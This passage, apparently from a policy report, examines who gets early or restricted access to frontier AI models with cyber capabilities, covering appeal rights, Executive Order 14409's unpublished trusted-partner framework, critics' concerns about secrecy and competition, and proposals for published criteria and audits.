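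### Criteria, reasons and appeals

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone can do if they are denied access. The answers differ a good deal between schemes.

| Scheme | Are the criteria public? | What can a refused applicant do? |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Yes, in thirteen guidelines | Get written reasons and appeal |
| Select-agent approval | Yes, apart from some discretion | Appeal |
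| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | The basic requirements are, but not the checks behind them | Perhaps try again, though support staff can't explain or override the decision |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Yes, with lists of accepted evidence | Reapply after seven days |
| Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 | No | The order gives them no enforceable rights |

Anyone can read the criteria for a security clearance, even though the clearance system protects some of the government's most sensitive secrets. The government can evidently keep information secret without hiding the rules for who may see it.

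Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal. If the developer's rule is wrong for an applicant's case, the developer will reject her again when she reapplies. In an appeal, someone else reviews whether the rule made sense.

However, appeals also admit some malicious users and take up reviewers' time. Suppose that 300 of the 999 honest people in the illustration appeal, along with all 16 malicious ones, and that the reviewer reinstates 80% of the honest and 20% of the malicious. The programme gains 240 honest users, but the number of malicious users rises from 4 to about 7. At an hour per case, the reviews would take one person roughly eight weeks. Appeals may well be worthwhile for a lower tier, where each user can do less damage, but they are harder to justify for the most dangerous models.

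Explaining a refusal also helps a liar improve the next application. A developer can limit this by naming the requirement the applicant failed without revealing how it detected the problem. If the developer writes "We could not confirm your employer," an honest applicant can see what to correct, but a dishonest one learns little new.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Since June the US government has also had a part in choosing who gets powerful models first. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the full text. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

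1. ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a *covered frontier model*
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other *trusted partners*
3. work with the government to select those trusted partners, who get the model early

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities.

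The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Developers and officials choose partners together, but the order doesn't settle who decides if they disagree. Partners get a model before its release, while users approved under Daybreak or Anthropic's programme get weaker safeguards, possibly long after release.

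The order directs the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, to help smaller operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order provides no new money, and the Stimson Center points out that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a utility that officials left out could not sue under it.

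### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials presented the finished framework to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it doesn't require officials to keep the rest of the framework private.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's review, developers must store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Even Axios' sources didn't know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

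The secrecy affects competition among defenders. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access without any published eligibility criteria. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls this industrial policy without accountability. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". A security firm that gets a model a month before its rivals can find flaws and build products that those rivals can't match.

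It also affects competition among developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Excluding open models might instead help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and developers without access to the framework can't tell which applies to them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

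Critics also dispute that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released first to a small group at the government's request, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. The center is left-leaning, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used almost the same phrase. "Licensing" is slightly too strong, because a developer could legally refuse, though few would want to risk it after what happened to Anthropic.

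The center adds that officials could secretly give one political party early access and deny it to the other. Nobody has reported this happening. If the criteria for access were published, a party that was left out would have grounds to complain.

### Proposals and the position in December

Most proposals would leave the technical tests classified but publish the rules for choosing partners. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo on how to strengthen the order, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invite public comment and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. The Federation warns that without such criteria, partners may be chosen because of existing relationships, which would put smaller infrastructure firms at a disadvantage.

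A precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to bring government and industry together. The first members were mostly large vendors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and CISA never published clear criteria for membership. CISA's advisory committee later urged it to explain how to join.

Criteria based on function could help some of the people that institutional licensing leaves out. A volunteer whose code runs in a thousand hospitals performs an important function, even if she has no company, audit or political connections. But NIST would have to write the criteria so that individuals could meet them, and the memo focuses mainly on firms.

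De Mooy argues that a developer that disagrees with the government's decision on its model should get written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. The public should get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while the government's methods have stayed secret. The same rights would suit an organisation that officials refuse as a partner, and yearly figures on refusals would make favouritism easier to spot.

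In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes replacing the voluntary framework with mandatory review of frontier models, and giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Sexton suggests that either a government centre or licensed private auditors could review the models. Private auditors might be better protected from political pressure, but the developers would pay them, which could produce the same problem as paying for background checks by the case. Neither option settles who counts as a trusted defender.

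RUSI contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. The Act is a good precedent for the government's own access, but it is less helpful for choosing which companies get early access as trusted partners, because the powers RUSI describes concern testing models.

None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), and does not appear to have come out since. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.

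The White House has moved faster on a separate agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. They are due to hire the auditors by 31 December, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

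The accord concerns how companies control their models, and its reported terms don't mention who gets access to restricted capabilities. But an auditor already inside the company could also check a random sample of refused applications to see whether the company followed its own criteria. The company wouldn't have to publish anyone's name, and a wrongly refused freelancer would no longer depend on the company to notice the mistake.
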